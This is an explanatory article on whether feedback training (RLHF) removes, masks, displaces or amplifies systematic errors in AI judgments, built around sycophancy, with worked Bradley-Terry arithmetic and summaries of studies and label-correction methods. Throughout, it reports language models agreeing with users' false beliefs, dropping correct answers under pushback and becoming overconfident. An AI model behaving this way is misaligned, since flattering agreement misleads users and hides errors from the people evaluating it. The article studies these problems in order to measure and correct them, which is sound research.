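# Does Human Feedback Remove Systematic Errors in AI Judgments or Reshape Them?

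## Feedback training, and what removing an error would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of answers they prefer. OpenAI established the standard procedure in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made the method widely known.

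Developers use feedback training partly to improve models' judgments. An AI judgment is any output that assesses something, such as whether a claim is true, how good an essay is, what a job applicant is like, or how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. Errors in these judgments follow patterns. For example, models agree with mistaken users, rate people lower for speaking a dialect, or express more confidence than the evidence supports. Human feedback can correct such a pattern, but it can also hide it, shift it elsewhere or strengthen it.

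### How the training works

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about Florida's governor, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

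Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same next-token prediction task, using examples of questions with good answers. InstructGPT used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 about a million.

Preference labels come next. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. The rater may be a person or another AI model, and models now supply much of this data in openly published recipes. A label usually contains only the choice, so a rater who picks an answer for its accuracy leaves the same record as one who picks it because it flatters the user.

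Developers turn the labels into numbers by training a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

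Some versions of the formula multiply the reward difference by a rater's consistency, written κ. At κ = 0 the rater picks at random, and at a high κ the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. Consistency differs from accuracy, since a rater can prefer the wrong answer every time.

The last stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

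expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where π_start is the starting model, the model as it was before this stage. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, one draws answers from the new policy, asks how many times more probable each answer is than it was under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want. A policy with no restraint drifts towards answers that score well without being good.

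The number β is the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty small and lets training push hard towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention, but many papers use β for the penalty itself, so in those papers a large β keeps the model close to where it started. For example, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a penalty of 0.02, which is an optimisation strength of 50. From here on, β always means optimisation strength, with other papers' values converted.

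The objective's exact solution is a policy that gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) × e^(β r(x,y)). If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward one point higher, training makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. In this idealised form, feedback training reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

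In practice developers approximate the solution in several ways:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities in small steps, with a cap on how much a single update can change. A second network estimates the reward to expect, so that the update responds to answers that beat expectation.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the group.
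- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, widening the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, with a loss that follows from the same objective.
- Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. It draws N answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward, so N does the work that β does in training.

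### Random and systematic error

Suppose two models mark a hundred essays that all deserve 60. The first gives each essay either 50 or 70 with equal chance, and the second gives every essay 55. The second model is closer on every essay, since it is off by 5 points rather than 10. But the first model's average will typically be within about a point of 60, because its high and low marks cancel, while the second model's average is still 55.

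The first model has random error, or noise. The second has systematic error, or bias, which is error in the same direction across many cases. Most judgments contain both. If the bias is b and the spread of the noise is s, the average of n independent judgments has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. Averaging more judgments reduces the second term but not the first. In the example, the two models are equally accurate when four marks are averaged, and the noisy model is more accurate when more than four are. The same applies to preference labels, so collecting more labels from raters who share a bias does not remove it.

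An average over all cases can also hide a bias. If a model marks essays in one dialect 5 points too low and an equal number of other essays 5 points too high, its overall average is correct even though every mark is wrong. Any test for systematic error therefore has to specify the cases in which the errors are expected to go in the same direction.

### Errors from pretraining and errors from raters

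A trained model's errors can come from the text it learned from or from the feedback it received. The best-studied case is sycophancy, endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unwise. Many researchers have traced it to raters, and they have some reason to. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways raters' labels could come to favour agreement. A rater may prefer the answer that feels more supportive of the user, or may share the user's misconception and so prefer the answer that repeats it. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

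Base models complicate this account because they have had no feedback training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, from base model to release. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how the probabilities of the options changed. Every base model already shifted towards the option named in the sentence, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the direction of the difference was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

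The result was different when the user pushed back after an answer by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base did. Most released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely. They also dropped between 6% and 52% of the answers they held most firmly, depending on the model.

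This second behaviour does not necessarily come from the raters, because post-training includes instruction tuning as well as preference labels. In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned version gave way most often, and preference training then lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, another open model, the rate rose at every stage.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a wider range of models, testing 741 saved versions from 30 lineages. They presented a short moral account, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and had the user either oppose it or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control because models also abandon verdicts without pressure; one OLMo 3 version did so with a probability of 0.46. In most lineages, models already yielded more to opposition than to the neutral remark before post-training began. This difference typically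 changed by 0.11 on the probability scale from base model to release, rising in some lineages and falling in others. In OLMo 3 7B, its largest jump, from 0.24 to 0.59, came late in pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions.

These two studies seem to disagree about whether base models give way in conversation, probably partly because their designs differ. Yao and colleagues tested correct answers that the models had reached themselves, while Huang and Cai tested verdicts planted in the conversation, which a model may have favoured only weakly or not at all. The OLMo 3 result suggests another reason. A recent base model may already have been trained on instruction-style text, so testing it before post-training doesn't rule out the influence of assistant-like writing.

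Preference data that come from another model can also introduce errors. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank and colleagues report that DPO can pass on a teacher model's habits, including sycophantic agreement, through preference data that looked harmless, although they had not removed every reference to the behaviour from the data. Without measuring the starting model, nobody can tell whether feedback training added an error or failed to remove it.

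### The running example

Suppose the starting model correctly answers a set of factual questions when the user offers no opinion. When the user adds "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong, the model agrees with X 30% of the time, even though it can answer the question correctly.

The figure is invented but not unusual. Under almost the same conditions, Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models followed the user on 12% to 52% of questions. When the user said the same sentence in reply to an answer the model had already given, the range rose to between 61% and 100%. An agreement rate therefore applies only to a particular wording at a particular point in the conversation.

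The 30% is also an average, which could come from a model that agrees three times in ten on every question or from one that always agrees on 30 questions out of a hundred and never on the rest. The idealised training described above could change the first model but not the second, which never gives a correcting answer on those 30 questions for training to make more likely. Huang and Cai found that real models trained from the same base in different ways yield on different questions, even where their average scores are similar.

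### What training can do to the error

Feedback training can take the running example in at least six directions.

| Result | What happens to the 30% | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Agreement falls to about zero however the user expresses the belief, and no other error grows | Direct and indirect tests, together with tests for other errors |
| Reduction | Agreement falls to 12% in direct and indirect tests alike; the 12% is residual bias | The same questions before and after training |
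| Masking | Agreement falls to 2% for "I think the answer is X" but stays near 30% when the user builds X into the question | Indirect tests, or the probabilities behind the answers |
| Displacement | Agreement falls to 5%, and the model now expresses more certainty when it is wrong | Tests for errors that the correction did not target |
| Amplification | Agreement rises to 45% | The same test on the starting model |
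| Overcorrection | Agreement falls to 3%, and the model now also rejects X when X is right | Questions on which the user is correct |

Several of these can happen together. For example, a correction might mask one part of an error and displace another. If a direct test of agreement were the only measure, every row except amplification would look like a success.

Masking can be hard to spot, because a model may agree with users less often even when their opinions influence it as much as before. Yao and colleagues distinguish the lead, which is how strongly a model favours its own answer over the user's before hearing the user's opinion, from the push, which is how much that opinion reduces the lead. Both are measured in log-odds. A model with a lead of 1 that receives a push of 2 changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 4 and leaves the push at 2, the model keeps its answer and the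 agreement rate falls. They found something close to this in practice, with post-training multiplying the lead by between two and twenty, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. A larger lead also makes a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated displacement directly, and call it reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so measuring only that would not have revealed either problem. Without the length penalty, the same training did not change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the penalty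 caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by whether the true quality of the answers rose or fell and whether some other irrelevant feature of the answers changed. They use "overcorrection" to mean that true quality fell while no other irrelevant feature changed, whereas in the table it means that the opposite error has appeared.

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers gathered in advance. Lamparth and colleagues' main theorem is that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a real success from displacement or a loss of quality, even if the tester has access to the true reward. To tell them apart, the tester must measure several features at once in answers that a policy gives after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough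 to certify success. The proof covers methods that edit one feature of a reward. It does not show that the surveyed corrections failed, but the reported evidence does not settle whether they worked.

The direction of amplification depends on the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers that show an error minus the average reward of answers that do not. Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs when this gap favours agreement, after weighting by how often the starting model gives each kind of answer.

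### What a judgment is checked against

To call a judgment an error, one needs something to compare it with. Four reference standards appear in this field.

The simplest way to identify an error is to compare a judgment with a known answer. Question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, come with answer keys. With many questions, researchers can also use the keys to detect when a model is too confident or not confident enough. Yao and colleagues found that released models typically assigned their chosen answer on MMLU a probability of at least 0.89, well above the share of questions they answered correctly. Most of what people ask an assistant has no answer key, so it can't be checked this way.

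The second standard is invariance to an irrelevant change. The tester alters something that should make no difference, such as the dialect of an essay or the name on a job application, and checks whether the verdict changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. Huang and Cai applied this test to moral accounts by comparing a model's verdict after the user called an action wrong with its verdict after the user called the same action acceptable. A difference shows that the user's opinion affected the verdict, but not which verdict was better. A model can also pass while being wrong in the same way every time.

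Researchers can check predictions against later outcomes. If a model assigns an 80% chance to each of a hundred events, about 80 should happen. But outcomes take time, and a judgment can affect the outcome used to test it. For example, an applicant whom a model rejects never gets the chance to do the job well.

For essays, diagnoses and legal arguments, the remaining standard is often the judgment of an expert who has time and access to the relevant facts. This is better than a quick preference label, but experts disagree and may share the bias being tested.

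One problem with invariance is that somebody has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. Suppose a question has four options, users who offer an opinion are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other three options. If a model gave option X a 20% chance, it should raise that to about 53% when the user suggests X, and so change its answer. If it gave X only a 2% chance, it should go no higher than about 8% and keep its answer. Agreement is an error when the model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. Several released models did badly by that test in the conversational results of Yao and colleagues. When the user named an alternative, they gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their least firm ones.

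Some questions have no answer that all reasonable people would accept. Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. One reader may prefer the regular rhymes of the first and another the looser second, and neither is mistaken. A reward model trained on such preferences learns a taste, and if most raters share that taste, the model will favour it in every case. Whether this is a bias depends on how the model's judgment is meant to be used. It may accurately predict what those raters would choose, but there is no agreed standard for checking it as a verdict on the poem's quality.

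Moral and political questions are harder because they mix facts with values. If two users ask a model for its own assessment of a tax, and it tells one that the tax is unjust and the other that it is fair, it has failed a test of invariance. The same answers are appropriate if each user asked for the best case for their side. The first standard still applies to the factual part, such as how much revenue the tax raised. For the rest, a tester can look for inconsistency between users or compare the model's description of the disagreement with the views people hold. Neither check establishes that one side is right, so a change in the model's position after training is not by itself evidence that training removed an error or introduced a new one.

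## What more preference labels can and cannot correct

Raters make mistakes, so developers often collect several labels for each pair or collect more pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula shows which mistakes this can correct.

In one pair from the running example, the user has suggested a wrong answer, one reply corrects it, and the other agrees with it. Suppose raters with enough time and knowledge would lean towards the correct reply, giving it a reward 0.4 higher. Under the formula, a difference in reward equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A lead of 0.4 therefore gives the correct reply about 60% of the labels.

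### Noise shrinks a preference, and bias can reverse it

Now let 20% of the labels flip at random, because raters get tired or press the wrong button. The correct reply keeps 80% of the labels it would have won and gains 20% of those it would have lost, which comes to about 56%. In general, if a share ε of the labels flips, a win rate p becomes

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The lead over one half shrinks, but it does not change sign unless more than half of the labels flip.

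A bias instead adds to the log-odds. If raters' preference for agreement adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the agreeing reply, the log-odds of the correct reply fall from 0.4 to −0.4. The correct reply then wins about 40% of the labels, and the agreeing reply ranks above it.

More raters make the difference starker. The table gives the chance that a majority of independent raters picks the correct reply.

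| Number of raters | No error | 20% random flips | Bias of 0.8 towards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Noise makes each label less informative, so at a flip rate of ε a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to match the reliability of labels without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. If raters are biased toward the wrong verdict, adding more raters makes that verdict more certain.

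A reward model trained on these labels reproduces the same pattern. In the noisy case, where the correct reply wins 56% of comparisons, the model scores it 0.24 higher than the agreeing reply. In the biased case, where the correct reply wins 40%, the model scores it 0.4 lower. At an optimisation strength of 3, idealised training would double the odds of the correct reply against the agreeing one in the noisy case and divide them by 3.3 in the biased case.

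A bias changes the winner of a pair only where the true preference is smaller than the bias, so it does most damage on pairs that raters find hard to tell apart. If the correct reply were clearly better, with log-odds of 1.5, it would win 82% of the labels without the bias and still win 67% with it.

### Leanings that cancel, and noise that does not

Preference labels depend only on the difference in reward between two replies, so some rater biases don't affect the reward model. A rater who thinks poorly of every reply gives the same labels as a generous one, and a bias toward politeness has no effect when both replies are equally polite.

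Developers can also turn some biases into noise. For example, raters may favour whichever reply appears first, but software can shuffle the order. If appearing first adds 0.8 to a reply's log-odds, the correct reply wins 77% of the labels when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, or about 58% overall. The correct reply still wins most of the labels, so collecting more now helps. The same arithmetic applies if half the raters lean 0.8 towards agreement and half lean 0.8 against it. Shuffling cannot remove a bias towards agreement that all the raters share, because moving a reply on the screen doesn't change whether it agrees.

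In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which raters grade each comparison on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They corrupted a share of the labels, either by moving a label one step along the scale or by replacing it with a random grade. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them on two benchmarks that measure how often a model ranks the better of two answers higher.

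| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, one step | RewardBench, random grade | RM-Bench, one step | RM-Bench, random grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

The models still did much better than chance on RewardBench when half of the grades were replaced at random, as the flip formula predicts. They stopped learning only when every grade was random. Moving every label by one step did almost no harm, partly because one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Differences of three or four points between rows probably mean little, since the model trained with 100% of labels moved scored higher on RewardBench than the model trained with 75% moved.

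Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted labels by moving them one step up or down with equal probability. They call this "systematic shift" and conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases, but the corruption is noise in the sense used here. Their method learns cut-off points, the reward differences at which raters switch from "slightly better" to "better" and so on, and applies the same ones to every pair. These could adjust to raters who always exaggerate the strength of their preferences, but not to raters who always shift their grades towards the agreeing reply, because that reply is on the left in some pairs and on the right in others. The method would instead learn to give agreement a higher reward.

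Noise can also act as a bias if the error rate depends on which reply a rater would prefer on reflection. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer the correct reply but mislabel the pair 30% of the time, because checking a correction takes work. The other 40% would prefer the agreeing reply and mislabel the pair only 5% of the time. The correct reply then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%, or 44% of comparisons. The majority preference is reversed even though no rater favors agreement for its own sake, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the reversed result.

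This can happen even when the better reply still wins most comparisons in every type of pair that raters see. Suppose raters never compare corrections with agreements directly, but compare each with the reply "I don't know". The true reward is 1.0 higher for corrections than for that reply, and 0.8 higher for agreements. If labels are randomly flipped on 30% of the pairs with a correction and 5% of the pairs with an agreement, corrections win 59% of their comparisons and agreements win 67%. Both still beat "I don't know", but the reward model learns a lead of 0.37 for corrections and 0.71 for agreements, so it ranks agreements first.

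### Labels reveal only a sum

In the biased example, the true preference was 0.4 and the bias was −0.8, where positive values favour the correct reply. The labels depend only on the sum, −0.4. Raters with no bias who truly preferred the agreeing reply by 0.4 would produce the same labels, and so would raters with a true preference of 2 and a bias of −2.4. Ten thousand labels would fix the sum to within about 0.04 but would not show how much of it is preference and how much is bias. No number of labels can distinguish between these explanations, which statisticians call an identification problem.

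The usual quality checks don't reveal this bias. Two biased raters would agree on this pair 52% of the time, the same as two unbiased raters, because a 60–40 split produces the same agreement whichever reply is ahead. Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't reveal it either, because those labels contain the same bias. A reward model that has learned the bias would match 60% of them, while one that predicted the true preference would match only 40%.

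Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly tries to recover both. By their first theorem, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. In the one-line proof, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

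The theorem allows at least four explanations for a rater who keeps choosing agreeable answers. The rater may want nothing and choose from habit, want exactly those answers and choose perfectly, want the opposite and fail every time, or want true answers and have a weakness for agreement. Most people would find the last explanation the most natural, but the behaviour alone does not favour it. Observing the rater on more tasks would not show which explanation is right either, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every choice.

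Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to tell what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A full explanation must be enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanations from habit and from perfect choice add only a few instructions to that description, so both are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so an explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite is about as simple. These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

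They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, because it must record how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this argument as a conjecture. Whether or not it is true, anyone who infers preferences from choices needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them.

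The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier posed a similar question. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and complete data on how a person behaves, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A system that only has to imitate the person can avoid this problem. Christiano points out that the difficulty arises when the system has to find a better policy than the person's, because it must then separate the person's aims from their errors. Feedback training has the same difficulty whenever developers want a model's judgments to be better than its raters'.

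In practice, developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula assume, usually without saying so, that raters choose the better answer more often than not and that their errors are random. This assumption excludes both the rater who wants the opposite of every choice and the much more common rater with a bias of 0.8, whose bias the formula treats as part of the reward.

A different assumption helps only if it is accurate. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, stress that reward learning depends on an accurate model of how people decide, and cite work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan on how sensitive reward inference is to errors in that model. In the running example, any error in the assumed bias carries over in full to the estimated preference. If a developer observes log-odds of −0.4 and assumes a bias of 0.8, the estimate of the true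 preference is 0.4, which is right. An assumed bias of 0.5 gives 0.1, which is too small but has the right sign. An assumed bias of 0.3 gives −0.1, which again favors the agreeing reply.

### Checking a sample against trusted labels

One way to separate preference from bias is to obtain better labels for a small random sample. Suppose a developer has 10,000 cheap labels, in which the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time. Experts then label 400 of the same kind of pairs carefully. On those pairs the agreeing reply again wins 60% of the cheap labels, but only 40% of the expert ones. The cheap labels are therefore about 20 points too favourable to agreement, and the corrected estimate is

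60% + (40% − 60%) = 40%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does not require a theory of why the cheap labels are wrong, because it measures the bias directly from the checked pairs.

The precision of the result depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. If they disagree on a share D of the checked pairs, the squared standard error is

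0.24/10,000 + (D − 0.2²)/400

With disagreement on 40% of pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, which is easily small enough to detect a bias of 20 points. But the 400 expert labels alone would give the same estimate of 40% with a standard error of only 2.4 points, so adding the cheap labels in this way makes the estimate less precise.

A refinement gives the cheap labels less influence:

expert average + λ × (cheap average on all pairs − cheap average on checked pairs)

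If the checked pairs are a random sample, the bracket averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction. When the labels disagree on 40% of pairs, the best weight is about 0.24, and the standard error returns to 2.4 points. If they disagreed on only 20% of pairs, the minimum possible here, the best weight would be about 0.64 and the standard error 1.9 points. The developer would need about 700 expert labels to reach that precision with expert labels alone, so even in this favourable case, the 10,000 biased labels improve precision about as much as 300 more expert labels would.

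*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to training. It uses labels from a cheap AI "teacher" and a smaller set of human labels, but the method would work the same way if careless human raters replaced the AI and experts provided the smaller set. The paper cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, unbiased corrections can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many labels the judge provides.

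Training adjusts a model in a direction given by a gradient. At each step, ABC-Align computes one gradient from the trusted labels, one from the teacher's labels on the same examples, and one from the teacher's labels on a large batch of other examples. The difference between the first two gradients is an estimate of the error that the teacher's labels introduce. An earlier method, PP-SSL, always corrects for the full difference. This keeps the gradient unbiased, but a small trusted sample measures the difference imprecisely, and adding more teacher labels cannot remove the resulting random error.

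ABC-Align applies only a fraction a of the correction. When the teacher's labels are very numerous, the fraction that minimises the total squared error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the teacher's bias and S/n is the random error that remains with n trusted examples. The same formula can be applied to the estimate from 400 expert labels, where S/n is about 0.00056 if the labels disagree on 40% of pairs. A bias of 20 points calls for 99% of the correction and leaves 0.3 points of bias. If the bias were 1 point and the random error unchanged, the formula would call for only 15% of the correction, leaving most of the bias in place.

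The method therefore leaves some bias by design, in exchange for a smaller total error. This is often sensible for a single estimate, but less so over many training steps, because random errors in the gradient partly cancel while a persistent bias does not. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant that reduces the remaining bias towards zero over time.

Most of the experiments with ABC-Align test it against random noise. To imitate a teacher on real preference data, the researchers usually flipped correct labels at random. With 20% of the teacher's labels flipped and human labels on only 1% of the examples, a reward model trained with ABC-Align agreed with held-out human labels 77% of the time, compared with 70% for one trained with PP-SSL and 64% for one trained on the human labels alone. The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a policy with DPO, again using random flips.

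Two of the experiments involve bias. One was a simulation with 50 trusted labels and 5,000 teacher labels, in which the teacher's reward was tilted by a controlled amount. ABC-Align nearly matched training on teacher labels alone when the tilt was small, and its accuracy fell gradually as the tilt grew. The other experiment used actual reward models as teachers and had human labels for 5% of the examples. The reward models' disagreements with people were concentrated on features such as length and formatting.

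| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Collecting more labels amounts to pooling them all, which did worse than using the human labels alone once the teacher was poor enough. Correcting for the teacher's errors avoided this. But some of the ABC-Align results are difficult to explain. The method did better with the second-best teacher than with the best. It also gained 5 points over human labels alone when the teacher was an untrained model whose labels matched people's no better than chance. A method that gave no weight to a useless teacher's labels should have scored about the same as human labels alone, near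 66%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from something other than bias correction, such as a smoothing effect on training.

Accuracy also measures the bias only indirectly. A reward model could agree with people more often overall and still prefer long answers too much, so these figures show that the correction improved the reward, but not that it eliminated the preference for length or formatting.

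The approach works only if the checked pairs resemble the rest and the trusted labels are free of the bias being measured. A sample of easy factual questions would reveal little about bias on political ones. If the experts liked agreement as much as the other raters did, the two sets of labels would match and the estimated bias would be zero. Even a representative sample measures only the average bias. If the developer in the example wanted separate corrections for ten topics, each would be estimated from 40 checked pairs and have a standard error of about 10 points.

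### Discounting labels that look biased

The other source of information is a model of the bias itself. Horter and colleagues use the version of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes rater consistency κ, and give every label its own value:

κ = σ(k(θ − D))

Here D is the estimated probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply κ falls around it. An AI judge estimates D after reading the prompt and the two answers. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so κ fell from 0.95 at a D of 0.3 to 0.05 at a D of 0.5.

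κ describes noise, since a low value means that the rater chooses nearly at random, but it can also counteract a bias by giving some labels less weight than others. Suppose three of every four labels favour a biased answer. With κ fixed at 1, the reward model scores that answer 1.1 higher than the correct one. If the three biased labels have a κ of 0.05 and the remaining one a κ of 0.95, it scores the correct answer about 2.6 higher. Giving all four labels the same low κ would only rescale the rewards, and the biased answer would stay ahead.

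Horter and colleagues used questions on which people make well-known reasoning errors. One is the Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Each question had two answers, one correct and one that shows the error. They simulated raters who chose the erroneous answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a language model against it with GRPO.

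On a dataset with 29 types of bias, Mistral 7B answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training. Ordinary feedback training lowered its accuracy to 1.8%, while training with a κ that varied by label raised it to 67.6%. Fixed values of κ between 0.1 and 1 and random values failed in about the same way as ordinary training. When the raters' choices were evenly split, accuracy was 47.9% with ordinary training and 82.7% with the variable κ. When five labels in six were biased, it was 1.8% with ordinary training and 53.5% with the variable κ. On a separate truthfulness test, the corrected model scored half a point lower than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

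On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, discounting labels helped only when the discount used the judge's estimate of whether the rater's actual choice showed the error. That method gave 54.6% correct answers, compared with 9.9% from ordinary training. Discounting by how likely the question was to tempt people into an error gave 9.4%, no better than ordinary training. This second discount treats the bias as noise and reduces the weight of right and wrong choices equally, so the majority choice stays the same.

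The result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the larger dataset, the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy all improved by more than 80 points compared with ordinary training. The four types on which its accuracy was below 55% improved by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and reversed its scores there. They also used labelled examples to choose k and θ. Their method therefore still needs a trusted sample, but uses it to calibrate the judge rather than to measure the raters' bias directly.

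Discounting cannot correct an error that every rater makes, because there are no correct choices to give more weight to. κ never falls below zero, so it can reduce the effect of a biased label but cannot count the label as evidence for the other answer. The reward model would therefore still learn the error. Measuring the bias with a trusted sample would reveal the error, provided that the experts did not share it.

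The judge's task is also easier with simulated raters than it would be with real ones. Each pair contained one answer built to show a named error, and the correct answer was known. A real rater may choose the agreeing reply because it flatters the user, because it explains the point more clearly, or because the user is right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism, but defend it for errors that psychologists have documented over decades. Disputed moral and political questions lack a similar body of evidence, and the judge's view of what counts as a bias would itself be a normative assumption. Language models used as judges can also be sycophantic, and a judge that shared the raters' preference for agreement would discount replies that correct the user.

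## Choosing who judges and what they can see

Correcting biased labels requires trusted labels or an accurate model of the bias, and both are hard to get. Developers can also try to reduce the bias at its source by choosing different raters or giving them more information. The better change depends on why the raters make the error.

### Shared mistakes and support for the user

Shapira and colleagues use the term self-agreement for raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs. When raters share a user's misconception, this preference favours replies that agree with it. Suppose raters who share the misconception pick the agreeing reply 75% of the time, and other raters pick it 35% of the time. The agreeing reply then gets 47% of the labels if 30% of the raters hold the misconception, and 55% if half of them do.

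Raters can favour replies that match their own beliefs or replies that support the user, and varying the user's opinion helps distinguish the two. A rater who believes X and favours their own view will prefer replies that endorse X even when the user argued against it, while a rater who favours support will prefer whichever reply agrees with the user.

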